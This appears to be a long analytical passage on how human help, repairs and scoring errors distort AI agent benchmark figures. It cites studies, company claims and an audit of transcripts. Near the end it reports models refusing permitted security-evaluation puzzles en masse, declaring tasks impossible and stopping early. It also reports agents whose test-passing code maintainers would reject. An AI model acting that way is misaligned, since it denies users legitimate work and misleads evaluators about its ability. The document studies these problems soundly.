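After any of the first three, the agent still has to choose and carry out the steps, so a success is good evidence of ability, though not of autonomy. The boundaries are less firm than the table suggests. If a person types "continue" only when an agent has stopped too early, the agent learns that its work is unfinished. Answers to an agent's questions also differ in how much they help. Only the user can say which company's shares to buy, but an agent that asks which command will fix an error is asking for part of the solution.

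When an agent succeeds after a person gives it a hint, corrects it or takes over, the success is evidence of what the two can do together. Stopping a run is also an intervention, although the table omits it. The person who stops a run does none of the task, but may end an attempt in which the agent would have recovered.

Human help is hardest to correct for when the transcript doesn't record it. If a person takes over in the same browser or editor as the agent, the transcript shows only that a page or file has changed. If a person repairs the agent's output, they do so after the transcript ends. A person can also choose among several runs. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time, and a person runs it three times on each task and keeps the best output. If the runs are independent and the person always recognises a good output, the success rate is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. This is pass@3, but each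 transcript shows an agent working alone, so a reader could easily mistake the 78% for pass@1.

### What an intervention log must hold

Because transcripts leave out so much, a harness needs a separate log of interventions. The table shows one entry from an invented run in which a shop employee notices that the agent is about to refund too much.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
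| Time | 14:32, after the agent's 18th action | Shows how far the agent got alone |
| Person | Employee B, refunds team | Shows whether the result depends on who was supervising |
| Type | Correction | Separates removed blocks from supplied work |
| Content | "Refund $40, not $400" | Lets a reviewer check the type |
| Who asked for it | Nobody; the employee stepped in | Separates an agent that sought help from one that needed rescue |
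| State before | Saved database and conversation, with a $400 refund pending | Lets someone restart the run from this point |
| State after | The same records, with the refund changed to $40 | Shows what the person changed |

The entry should include the minutes spent on a repair, or the number of outputs the person rejected when choosing among several.

The log should also record whether anyone was watching each run and how they could have intervened. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a run with no entries had no help or had help that nobody recorded.

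### When people step in

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, kept a log with several of these fields. They asked 20 people to each do 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override at any time. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and each participant chose the other ten. For every step, the researchers recorded the action, whether the person or the agent took it, the time, and a snapshot of the page.

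On average, people took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in the shared tasks and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in the tasks they chose. (These averages imply about 500 human steps over the 400 runs. The paper gives a total of 1,476, so one of the figures must be wrong or count something else.)

The participants gave three main reasons for stepping in:

- The agent had made a mistake or was repeating itself.
- The agent's choice went against a preference, often one that the user had not mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste.
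- The page contained something that the agent handled badly, such as a drop-down menu or a CAPTCHA.

Some people also took control before anything had gone wrong, particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat. But most of the reasons for stepping in involve a run in trouble, so assisted runs are not a random sample of all runs.

Guo and colleagues also sorted the participants into four groups by how they supervised the agent. "Hands-off" users almost never intervened. "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, then tended to keep control. "Hands-on" users intervened often and passed control back and forth. "Collaborative" users intervened briefly and earlier, and consistently handed control back. The researchers set their software to find four groups among only 20 people, so the study doesn't show that there are exactly four styles. An agent's unassisted success rate still depends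 partly on its supervisor, because nearly all of its runs would be unassisted under a hands-off user, while many would be assisted under a hands-on user.

Analysts might be able to correct for help going to troubled runs if they could predict from the transcript when users would intervene. Guo and colleagues trained models to make this prediction at each step. Their best model was right on 85.3% of steps, the same as always predicting no intervention. It caught some interventions, but it scored only 0.30 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of interventions caught with the share of predicted interventions that were correct. A correction based on such predictions would be weak.

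People may help an agent without explicitly intervening. CHI 2026 map's *Here, Let Me Help* reviews a laboratory study by Joohee Kim and colleagues in which 30 participants worked with a web agent. The study used 12 shopping, travel and information tasks on six live websites. The researchers distinguished explicit interventions from implicit ones, which they inferred from mouse movements and screen recordings. The review describes this as a coarse proxy for what people intended. It also reports that the reason for an intervention was related to its form, and that the task and the website affected behavior in different ways. Two equally able agents tested on different websites could therefore receive different amounts of help. Most participants were new to web agents, and experienced users might step in earlier.

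### The success rate without help

Suppose people supervise 100 runs of an agent and help in 40 of them.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Help | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The headline success rate is 65%, and the unassisted success rate is 40%. Neither measures how often the agent would have succeeded if nobody had been there to help.

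If people mostly help runs that are in trouble, dropping the assisted runs probably overstates how well the agent would have done alone. Dropping them leaves 40 successes in 60 runs, or 66.7%, which is higher than the headline rate and implies that the agent would have done slightly better without any help. As with dropped refusals, this calculation assumes that the missing runs would have gone as well as the others.

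The range used earlier for refusals also works here. If x of the 40 assisted runs would have succeeded alone, the success rate without help would have been (40 + x)/100. Since x lies between 0 and 40, the rate lies between 40% and 80%. This assumes the other 60 runs would have had the same outcomes, which is reasonable if the presence of a supervisor did not affect them.

The 80% figure requires that all 15 assisted runs that failed would have succeeded without help. If help never turned a success into a failure, those 15 runs would have failed anyway, so x can be at most 25 and the upper bound falls to 65%. This assumption is safe for a simple approval, which can hardly make a run worse, but less safe for hints, takeovers and decisions to stop a run, because the person may be mistaken.

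A good log can narrow the range further. Suppose that in 8 of the 25 assisted successes, the agent needed an approval it could not get by itself and had no permitted way around it. Those runs would have failed without a person, so the upper bound drops from 65% to 57%. Someone measuring ability would treat the same 8 runs differently, because an agent can lack an approval whether or not it is able to do the work.

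### Estimating what the agent would have done alone

To estimate the unassisted success rate rather than only put bounds on it, someone has to observe the agent continuing without help. One method is to withhold help at random. Whenever a supervisor asks to step in, the software records the request and randomly allows or blocks it. If the request is blocked, nobody helps the agent for the rest of that run.

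Suppose this happens in the example above, and the software leaves 20 of the 40 troubled runs without help. If 6 of those 20 succeed, the best estimate is that 30% of all 40 would have succeeded without help. This adds 12 successes, for an overall rate of 52%. With only 20 runs, the 95% interval for the 30% is about 15% to 52%, so the overall rate could plausibly be from 46% to 61%. That is narrower than the range from 40% to 65%, and it doesn't require assuming that help never does harm.

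The method suits test environments better than live services, because nobody should let an agent delete a real customer's data for the sake of an experiment. Supervisors who know that the software may refuse them might also ask to intervene earlier than they normally would. The result applies only to runs that these supervisors wanted to rescue, and other supervisors would choose different ones.

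The other method is to restart each assisted run from the state saved just before the first intervention and let the agent continue alone. The original user still gets the help, and the evaluator can do the restarts later. Each run needs several restarts because an agent's results vary between attempts. If the agent succeeds in 2 of 5 restarts of one run, that run adds 0.4 to the estimate of x, which is the sum over all 40 assisted runs.

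Restarting a run requires a complete copy of its state, including files, databases, running programs and any hidden reasoning the harness preserved. Outside services make this difficult because a flight may have sold out since the original run, and an email the agent sent can't be recalled. The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model. If the agent had stopped to ask a question, the harness has to send a reply before it can continue, such as a notice that nobody is available, and the wording may affect what the agent does next.

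### Scoring rules that charge for help

A benchmark can also count assisted successes but give them less credit. The TCR@k measure that Kolluri and colleagues use counts each intervention as one unit, regardless of what help it provided. BOTS v1, which Kassianik and colleagues used, instead sets a scoring penalty for each hint.

BOTS v1 has 31 scored questions worth 10,300 points in total. After a wrong answer, the software reveals the next hint, if the question has one. If the agent then answers correctly, it earns the question's points minus a deduction for the hints used. It earns nothing for a question it never answers correctly. On a 500-point question, for example, an agent that needed a hint with a 100-point deduction would earn 400 points.

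Kassianik and colleagues report both the share of questions that agents eventually answered correctly and the share of points they earned, averaged over three attempts at each question.

| Model | Correct answers | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.8% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.7% | 92.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.7% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.5% | 83.7% |

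Sol answered the most questions correctly but came third on points. Deductions for hints are a much more likely explanation for most of its lost points than the value of the questions it missed. Questions carry different numbers of points, so the ones each model missed could explain some of the difference between the columns, but Sol missed only 2 of its 93 attempts. Those two questions would have to be worth about 1,325 points each, four times the average, to account for the whole loss.

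The penalty for each hint reflects the judgment of the competition's designers and doesn't measure how much the hint raised an agent's chance of success. A wrong answer automatically triggers a hint, so the penalty also punishes guessing, and an agent can't decline the hint and try again. Other help carries no penalty. For 23 of the 31 questions, the researchers gave the agent background from earlier questions in the investigation, whether or not the agent could have found it alone.

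### Benchmarks with built-in help

Some benchmarks deliberately provide help so that researchers can compare results with and without it. In *LongCLI-Bench*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 20 long programming tasks that would take an expert more than 16 hours on average. In one condition, the agent could ask a person for guidance up to three times. The person explained what to do next but refused any request for code. In another, the agent received a human-written plan before it started. In a third, with no person involved, the agent made three successive attempts and saw the test results after each one.

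| Condition | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt alone | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Three attempts with test results | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Human plan | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Human guidance on request | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Plan and guidance | 50.0% | 61.7% |

Comparing the first and last rows suggests that human help raised Opus's success rate by 45 points. But test results alone, with no person involved, gave 38 of those points. Feng and colleagues describe the gains from this kind of self-correction as marginal, which their own figures contradict. If each percentage covers three runs of the 20 tasks, the difference between 55.0% and 61.7% is only four runs out of 60. The fair reading is that agents benefit greatly from learning that their work has failed, and that the additional value of a person is uncertain. (The test results are generous feedback, because an agent at work in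 a company may have no finished tests to consult.)

The agent gets the plan before the run starts, so the plan doesn't count as an intervention, and a success with it counts as unassisted. Yet the plan helped Opus as much as guidance during the run did. People can therefore raise an unassisted success rate a lot by putting their help into the instructions, and readers need to see the instructions to know how much of the work the agent did.

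*AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play the user and help the agent. If the agent's work meets less than 60% of the marking criteria, the simulated user lists the criteria the work failed and explains why. Human experts compared this feedback with their own in 50 runs and rated the agreement at 4.69 out of 5. The benchmark's "Pass@1" and "Pass@2" are the success rates within one and two rounds of feedback. They differ from the usual pass@k because the agent learns from each round.

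GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro both scored 28.1% on Pass@1, but on Pass@2, after feedback from a simulated user, GPT-5.2 rose to 53.1% and Gemini-3-Pro only to 37.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 9.4%. Agents that do equally well at first therefore seem to differ in their ability to use help, and a headline score that includes assisted runs mixes that ability with the ability to work alone. The samples are small, however, because all these percentages are multiples of 1/32 and so probably count the benchmark's 32 groups of tasks. DeepSeek's 9.4% would be just three groups. Although no person takes part, a success after this feedback should not count as unassisted, because the simulated user works from the marking criteria and so tells the agent more than most real users could.

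A user can also make a task harder. In *REALCLI*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 101 command-line tasks in two versions with the same final test. In one version, the agent receives complete instructions and works alone. In the other, it receives a partial request, and a scripted user supplies the rest along the way, with corrections, new constraints and decisions about permissions. Across 11 models in the Claude Code harness, the average pass rate was 47.4% when the agent worked alone and 46.8% with the user.

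The averages are similar, but many individual results changed. With the user, 17.9% of runs went from failure to success, and 18.5% went from success to failure. Two solo runs of the same task would also disagree some of the time, so the second figure is only limited evidence against the assumption that help never does harm. That assumption lowered the upper bound in the 100-run example from 80% to 65%. Averages over all 101 tasks are more informative. In the Terminus-2 harness, the model Hy3 fell from 33.7% alone to 22.8% with the user, while Kimi K3 rose from 35.6% to 47.5%.

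Liu and colleagues found that losses were concentrated in tasks where new requests had to fit with existing constraints. In these tasks, models often treated a new instruction as a replacement for the original goal. The scripted user is therefore not purely a helper, because it also withholds information and changes its requests. The results show that the 65% bound can't be relied on if the logged interventions include new instructions, but they don't show that answering an agent's question does harm.

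A pass with a user present is also weak evidence that the agent worked well with that user. Of the successful runs with a user, 91.0% failed at least one of the benchmark's collaboration checks, such as whether the agent asked for authorization or reported risks.

### Repair after the run

People usually repair an agent's output after grading, so the repair changes neither the transcript nor the score, even though the work may be useless without it. Figures that count accepted work, such as the share of a laboratory's merged code written by AI, may include work that people repaired first.

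The August 2025 *Research Update* from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated how much repair a passing run can need. METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects to an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the projects' own tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the proposed changes by hand and found that none was ready to merge into the project without further work.

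Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the project's tests had missed. METR estimated that repairing one of these four would take a person 26 minutes on average, compared with 42 minutes across all 15. The original human developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so repairing a passing change would still take about a third of the usual time, if these four tasks were of typical length. METR calls the estimates very rough, and its staff made them by comparing each change with the human version, without carrying out the repairs.

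Both projects have unusually strict standards, so an agent's work might need less repair elsewhere. The agent also used a basic harness, and METR did not claim that the results showed the best the agent could do.

In March 2026, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the 265 changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency.

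METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore adjusts each model's acceptance rate by dividing it by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted receives an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below it. The adjustment assumes that the maintainers would wrongly reject a good AI change as often as a good human one.

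The maintainers reviewed the other 31 changes, which had failed the tests, to look for false failures. They found valid changes for only one of the 27 software problems these changes covered. In this sample, the tests were far more likely to pass a change that a maintainer would reject than to fail one that a maintainer would accept.

Some rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, so they are false successes by any standard. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Whether these are false successes depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure working code or code that a project would accept. An accept-or-reject decision also doesn't show how much repair a change needs, so METR asked the maintainers to rate each change's progress towards being acceptable. Even when every change rated above 80% counted as a pass, the unadjusted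 pass rate was 23.8 points below the benchmark score.

The agents had one attempt and could not respond to the review, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. If an agent had revised a rejected change after reading a maintainer's comments and the maintainer had then accepted it, that would have been an assisted success.

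## How published figures treat human help

Benchmark designers can decide in advance what a person may do during a run. Companies that report how agents perform on their own projects have less control over human help, because the people who set the tasks also watch the work, correct it and use the results. To interpret their figures, a reader needs to know what counted as success, who judged it, and what people contributed.

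### OpenAI's figures for research tasks

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not include autonomy, and OpenAI adds that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

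OpenAI measured success with an "agentic classifier", an AI system that judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several groups. But over the last six months of data, more than half the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention. Those tasks are shorter than the longest ones in OpenAI's definition of the intern.

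OpenAI does not define "intervention" in the post, so the word could cover anything from typing "continue" to writing part of the code. When a researcher works with an agent in conversation, a classifier might wrongly count a new request as help, such as asking for a second chart after the agent has finished the first. It might also miss real help, such as a correction the researcher made in a separate editor.

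Even so, the statement puts an upper limit on unassisted success. Let s be the success rate for these tasks and h the share of successes that involved an intervention. The unassisted success rate is s × (1 − h), which is below s/2 because h is more than half. With a hypothetical s of 70%, fewer than 35% of the tasks would have succeeded without help.

Both numbers must describe the same tasks over the same period. Halving the success rate for July alone would be wrong, because h is a six-month average and may have changed as the agents improved. As in the earlier example of 100 supervised runs, the result is not the rate at which agents would have succeeded if nobody had stepped in.

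OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could raise or lower its figures. Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks, of which 56 succeed, 24 fail and 20 have an uncertain outcome. People helped with 32 of the 56 successes. The table shows how the results depend on the actual outcomes of the uncertain tasks.

| The 20 uncertain tasks | Success rate | Share of successes with help | Unassisted success rate |
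|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 70% | 57% | 30% |
| All failed | 56% | 57% | 24% |
| All succeeded with help | 76% | 68% | 24% |
| All succeeded without help | 76% | 42% | 44% |

A failure could be hard to confirm because the researcher gave up and closed the session, and a success because the researcher used the work without comment. These hard-to-confirm successes would tend to be unassisted, because a researcher who steps in usually writes something that shows how the task is going. If there were many of them, the share of successes that had help could fall below half, as in the last row, and the s/2 limit would no longer hold for the full set of tasks.

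The graph of success rates also omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This avoids drawing trends from too few cases, but it may remove the longest tasks if researchers rarely delegate them.

Some news coverage changed the meaning of the intervention figure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* correctly describes the tasks as expected to take a person four to eight hours. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes them as taking the agents that long. An agent may need only minutes for a task that would take a person six hours, so Kahn's readers would picture agents working alone for much longer between interventions.

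Both articles also use the word "required" for the interventions, whereas OpenAI wrote that the tasks "involved" one. The count of interventions can't show that each one was necessary, because a researcher might step in to save time when the agent would have recovered by itself. The stronger word is understandable, though, since OpenAI wrote in the preceding sentence that agents "still require significant human steering to be successful".

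### Measures of activity and authorship

Some figures can be mistaken for measures of what agents achieve. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, which compares the time agents spend running with the time people spend working. The agent total includes runs that fail and runs that a person has to correct repeatedly. Kahn presents the same number as more than three days of "research output" for every day that human researchers work, a claim OpenAI did not make.

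The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covers a figure that Anthropic published in June 2026. The article also reports that human code review had become the company's bottleneck as Claude generated more code. The figure measures authorship, so a line that Claude wrote counts as Claude's whether a reviewer approved it at once or asked for five corrections first. The percentage could therefore rise while human help per change stayed the same or grew. To measure unassisted success, Anthropic would need to report how many of Claude's changes reviewers accepted without asking for revisions, and how many of those later proved faulty.

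### The disputed enzyme discovery

A claim about a single result has no success rate to adjust, so assessing it depends on the account of how the agent reached the result. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists". (CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.) Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the discovery "Claude-led", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

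An AI can lead a project and still rely on people. By Anthropic's account, its scientists decided to look for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and told Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples". About 950 agents then worked for 21 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptase genes, picked 20 for a closer look, and decided for themselves which leads to pursue. One agent noticed a series of short, repeated DNA sequences beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments.

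On this account, people chose the subject, the agents led the search, and people then tested the result. Success meant noticing a pattern that nobody seemed to have described. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, and said only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the wider system. The system's function is still unknown, and the results appeared as a preprint that other scientists had not reviewed. The claims of novelty and independence therefore rested mainly on Anthropic's own judgment at the time of the announcement.

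Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes both. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched their work. In an interview for elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he said his team had identified the same sequences in 2022 but had not published them. He also said Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators.

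Mestre has another reason to think the two findings are the same. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian-language summary of New York Times reporting, his group identified the RNA molecules associated with these enzymes more than a year ago. He says it did so by analysing the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Anthropic says its AI found by itself.

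He suggests that either Anthropic used his data, which he considers less likely, or the company's scientists already knew about the sequences and deliberately guided Claude towards them with data they had prepared. He told elDiarioAR that he has no proof that Claude took the idea from his material.

According to The Insider, Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first point fits Mestre's account that his work was unpublished. The other two, if correct, make his first explanation much less plausible, but outsiders can't verify them without Anthropic's records. They don't directly answer his second explanation, because scientists can hear about unpublished work in other ways, though Mestre's suspicion isn't evidence that this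 happened.

Both groups may also have found the same thing independently, especially if they analysed the same data. Amodei said that a team at Stanford University had independently described a comparable but distinct system, so other people were evidently working on similar problems. If Claude and Mestre did work independently, Claude's result would be unaided by Mestre's work but not the first. Mestre's priority would settle whether Claude's finding was new, but not whether Claude reached it without help.

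Mestre suspects two kinds of help, but neither would count as an intervention because both would have come before the run started. Even a complete log of what people did during the 21 hours therefore could not settle the dispute. The full prompt and input data would show whether anyone steered the agents, and training records would show whether Claude was trained on his drafts. Another test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before he uploaded the relevant material. However, he has used Anthropic's models constantly for three years, so that model might have to be an old one, and it could fail simply because it was weaker.

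The announcement also gives little evidence of how reliably Claude makes discoveries. It describes one finding from a search by 950 agents, and a reader would need to know how many similar searches found nothing of interest.

### Research papers written by agents

Outside judges can reduce the problem of a company assessing its own agent. Some developers submit papers written by agents to conferences, where reviewers judge them without knowing who wrote them. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances, which is another form of choosing the best of several outputs.

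Later accounts of an accepted paper can also omit some of the human work behind it. The company Intology reported in 2025 that a leading conference on language technology had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. Kirgis and colleagues note in their table of earlier studies that people were involved in preparing the manuscript, reviewing it internally and answering the conference's reviewers, but in their main text they mention only manuscript preparation.

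In their own test, which they call a shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public. The researchers who wrote the paper then grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the judges have already spent months on the question. Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The first paper's question is whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The second paper's task is to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data.

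The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for model calls, further credit for experiments, a virtual machine and full web access. The table lists the main human contributions.

| What people supplied | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The research question, background and budgets | Before the run | Defined the task |
| Instructions and review tools, improved after two pilot runs | Before the run | Gave general guidance on doing research |
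| A fix for a fault in OpenClaw that crashed sessions | During the run | Removed a block |
| 24 more hours, included in the six days | After the agent had submitted a draft | Gave the agent a chance to improve its work |
| A request to make the paper more readable | After the agent had submitted its paper | Pointed out a fault for the agent to correct |

According to Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising paths. But the background for the second question comes close to a hint. It lists four features of these tabular models and describes a detector that doesn't use them as "leaving signal on the table". Like the plans in LongCLI-Bench, this kind of help isn't included in a count of interventions.

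The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and produced complete papers. In one case, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found and fixed the problem. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents resolved every such error except the fault in OpenClaw.

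Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the agents completed all the engineering "without human help". In their more detailed account, they say that people provided credentials, set up the repository and dealt with faults in the harness. Strictly, the engineering was an assisted success, because people fixed a fault in how OpenClaw handled Anthropic's models. It is still good evidence of the agents' ability, since people did none of the research engineering for them.

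The original researchers rejected both results, giving the first paper a 2 and the second a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They praised the literature reviews and found minor results of interest, but criticised the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing. In the second paper, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called this "a huge leap". Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

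Human help strengthens this negative result, because agents that failed even with extra time and advice would probably have done no better alone. The fix for OpenClaw could have hurt the agent's performance, since it reset the session 5 times in the first run and 14 times in the second, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. But Kirgis and colleagues found similar failures in both runs, so the resets are unlikely to be the main cause.

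Lack of resources is also an unlikely explanation, because both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. They settled on their approaches early, although their instructions called for longer exploration. AI reviewers repeatedly identified serious weaknesses, and the agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and report much the same failures. This time, software handled early stopping. If the agent stopped with time and money left, another model reviewed the paper and the harness restarted the agent with the review. On PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train small language models, someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its time ran out, according to a leaderboard note that Kirgis and colleagues quote.

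Telling an agent to "continue" counts as an intervention when a person does it, but an automatic restart counts as part of the harness. Both keep the agent from stopping too soon, so a developer can turn an assisted success into an unassisted one by automating the prompt. This is legitimate because users of that harness would no longer need to supply the help, but the success doesn't show that the model has learned when to continue.

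The judges in the shadow evaluation may have been biased, because they knew that an agent had written the papers, had already chosen their own approaches to the questions, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human control. They released the reviews so others can check the judgments, but withheld the detailed logs and agent-written paper for the study that was still unpublished. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance either, but since both papers were poor, this doesn't show whether it would have recognised a good one.

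Two research questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the results may not apply to more routine research or to stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They plan further tests with Fable 5 and Opus 5.

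## How scoring errors are found

A wrong score usually looks as plausible as a right one, so evaluators have to look for errors deliberately. The table lists the main methods, roughly in order of increasing effort.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run a do-nothing agent | Tasks that pass without any work | False successes that take some work to obtain |
| Run the reference solution | Broken tasks, and graders that reject the author's own answer | Graders that reject other valid answers |
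| Count the runs started, ended and graded | Missing, dropped or duplicated runs | Wrong grades |
| Label who produced each recorded action | Actions by the grader or simulated user that look like the agent's | Wrong grades |
| Search for refusal and denial messages | Refusals and blocks with standard wording | Unusual wording, and whether a block affected the result |
| Re-grade stored runs | Missing grades, and grades that depend on the software version | Errors in the grading rule itself |
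| Have a model read the tasks or transcripts | Contradictions within a task, and behavior that no search term captures | Some real faults, and it also raises false alarms |
| Have people read the transcripts | Most of the above, with reasons | Anything the transcript omits, and rare errors if the sample is small |

### Checks that need no reader

An agent that does nothing should fail every task, but one passed 38% of the original τ-bench airline tasks. Each task's reference solution should pass. If it fails, the task or the grader is faulty. Even if it passes, agents may be unable to complete the task. On AOS-Bench, some reference solutions passed only because they installed a testing program that the agents' containers lacked. Running the solution in the agent's own environment, with the agent's permissions, makes the check more informative.

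Counting the graded runs takes only a few lines of code. Liu found that half of the Generalist agent's runs on HAL had no grade, and recommends printing the graded fraction beside every score. A reader who saw "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have known not to compare that accuracy with another agent's.

A similar comparison exposes double counting. HAL's logs often contain two nested entries for the same model call, and HAL added up the cost of both, so it listed a run that cost $74.99 at $149.98. Either price is believable, but the total for all entries is exactly twice the total for the outermost ones, which indicates that calls were counted twice.

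HAL's records don't show whether the agent or the grader produced each action, so Liu had to work out which runs had been graded. His first rule checked only the end of each record and missed 73 graded runs. His corrected rule looks for the grader's actions anywhere in the record. Liu takes the agent's tool calls from the model's logged outputs and matches them, in order, with the recorded actions. Any action left over must be the grader's. A run counts as graded if the leftover actions include a copy of the reference solution or if the recorded score is above zero.

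Liu then tested the new rule. He ran the grader again at the recorded end of all 1,951 graded runs and got the recorded score every time. When he replayed only the agent's own actions, he reproduced 97% of Tool-Calling's scores and 84% of the Generalist's. In almost all of the Generalist's mismatches, the run had originally passed but failed on replay, so his corrected score for the Generalist is more likely too low than too high.

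Text searches work best for messages written by software, because the wording is fixed. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives "permission denied" and "command not found" as examples. Refusals are harder to find because their wording varies. When agents scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, Dubois and colleagues read some transcripts and found agents declining steps as "too dangerous". The researchers then searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which turned up a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently.

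Software can also find human help without using a model. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that extracts messages marked as human input, answers to the agent's questions, and decisions by Inspect's human approver. The tool can't find help that the harness didn't record.

Re-grading stored runs requires a control, as the broken telecom re-grade on τ²-bench showed. For example, an auditor can first re-grade runs whose correct score is known. Liu did this with a banking entry and got 0.2474, matching the official 24.74%. He also recommends that re-grading software stop, rather than just print warnings, when too many replayed tool calls return different results from the originals.

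### The UK AI Security Institute's review

In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute combined several of these methods on 6,390 transcripts. Nine models from two developers, called A and B, had each made ten attempts at 71 private security puzzles. The institute's staff worked in stages:

1. They read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks and noted anything that suggested a fault.
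2. They measured the length of the transcripts, the types of message and the use of each tool.
3. They searched for set phrases and had GPT-4.1 check individual messages for statements such as "the task can't be solved", on ten tasks that no model had solved and ten that models had solved.

Transcript length revealed the most serious problem. About 30% of model B4's transcripts contained around 800 messages, and 95% of B4's messages in those transcripts were refusals. B4 typically typed the refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Kassianik and colleagues' detection rule would have missed these refusals, because it ignores any turn that contains a tool call.

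The other checks found the following:

- A standard refusal phrase appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's.
- The developer's usage-policy warning appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts.
- On the unsolved tasks, models B1, B2 and B3 often stopped trying. In 20–60% of their messages, they declared the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do.
- The same three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the harness expected a call every time.

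The missing tool calls don't seem to come from broken tools, since every model called each tool at least once and malformed calls were negligible. But each missing call triggered an automatic prompt for the agent to continue, which used part of its token budget and may have hurt its performance.

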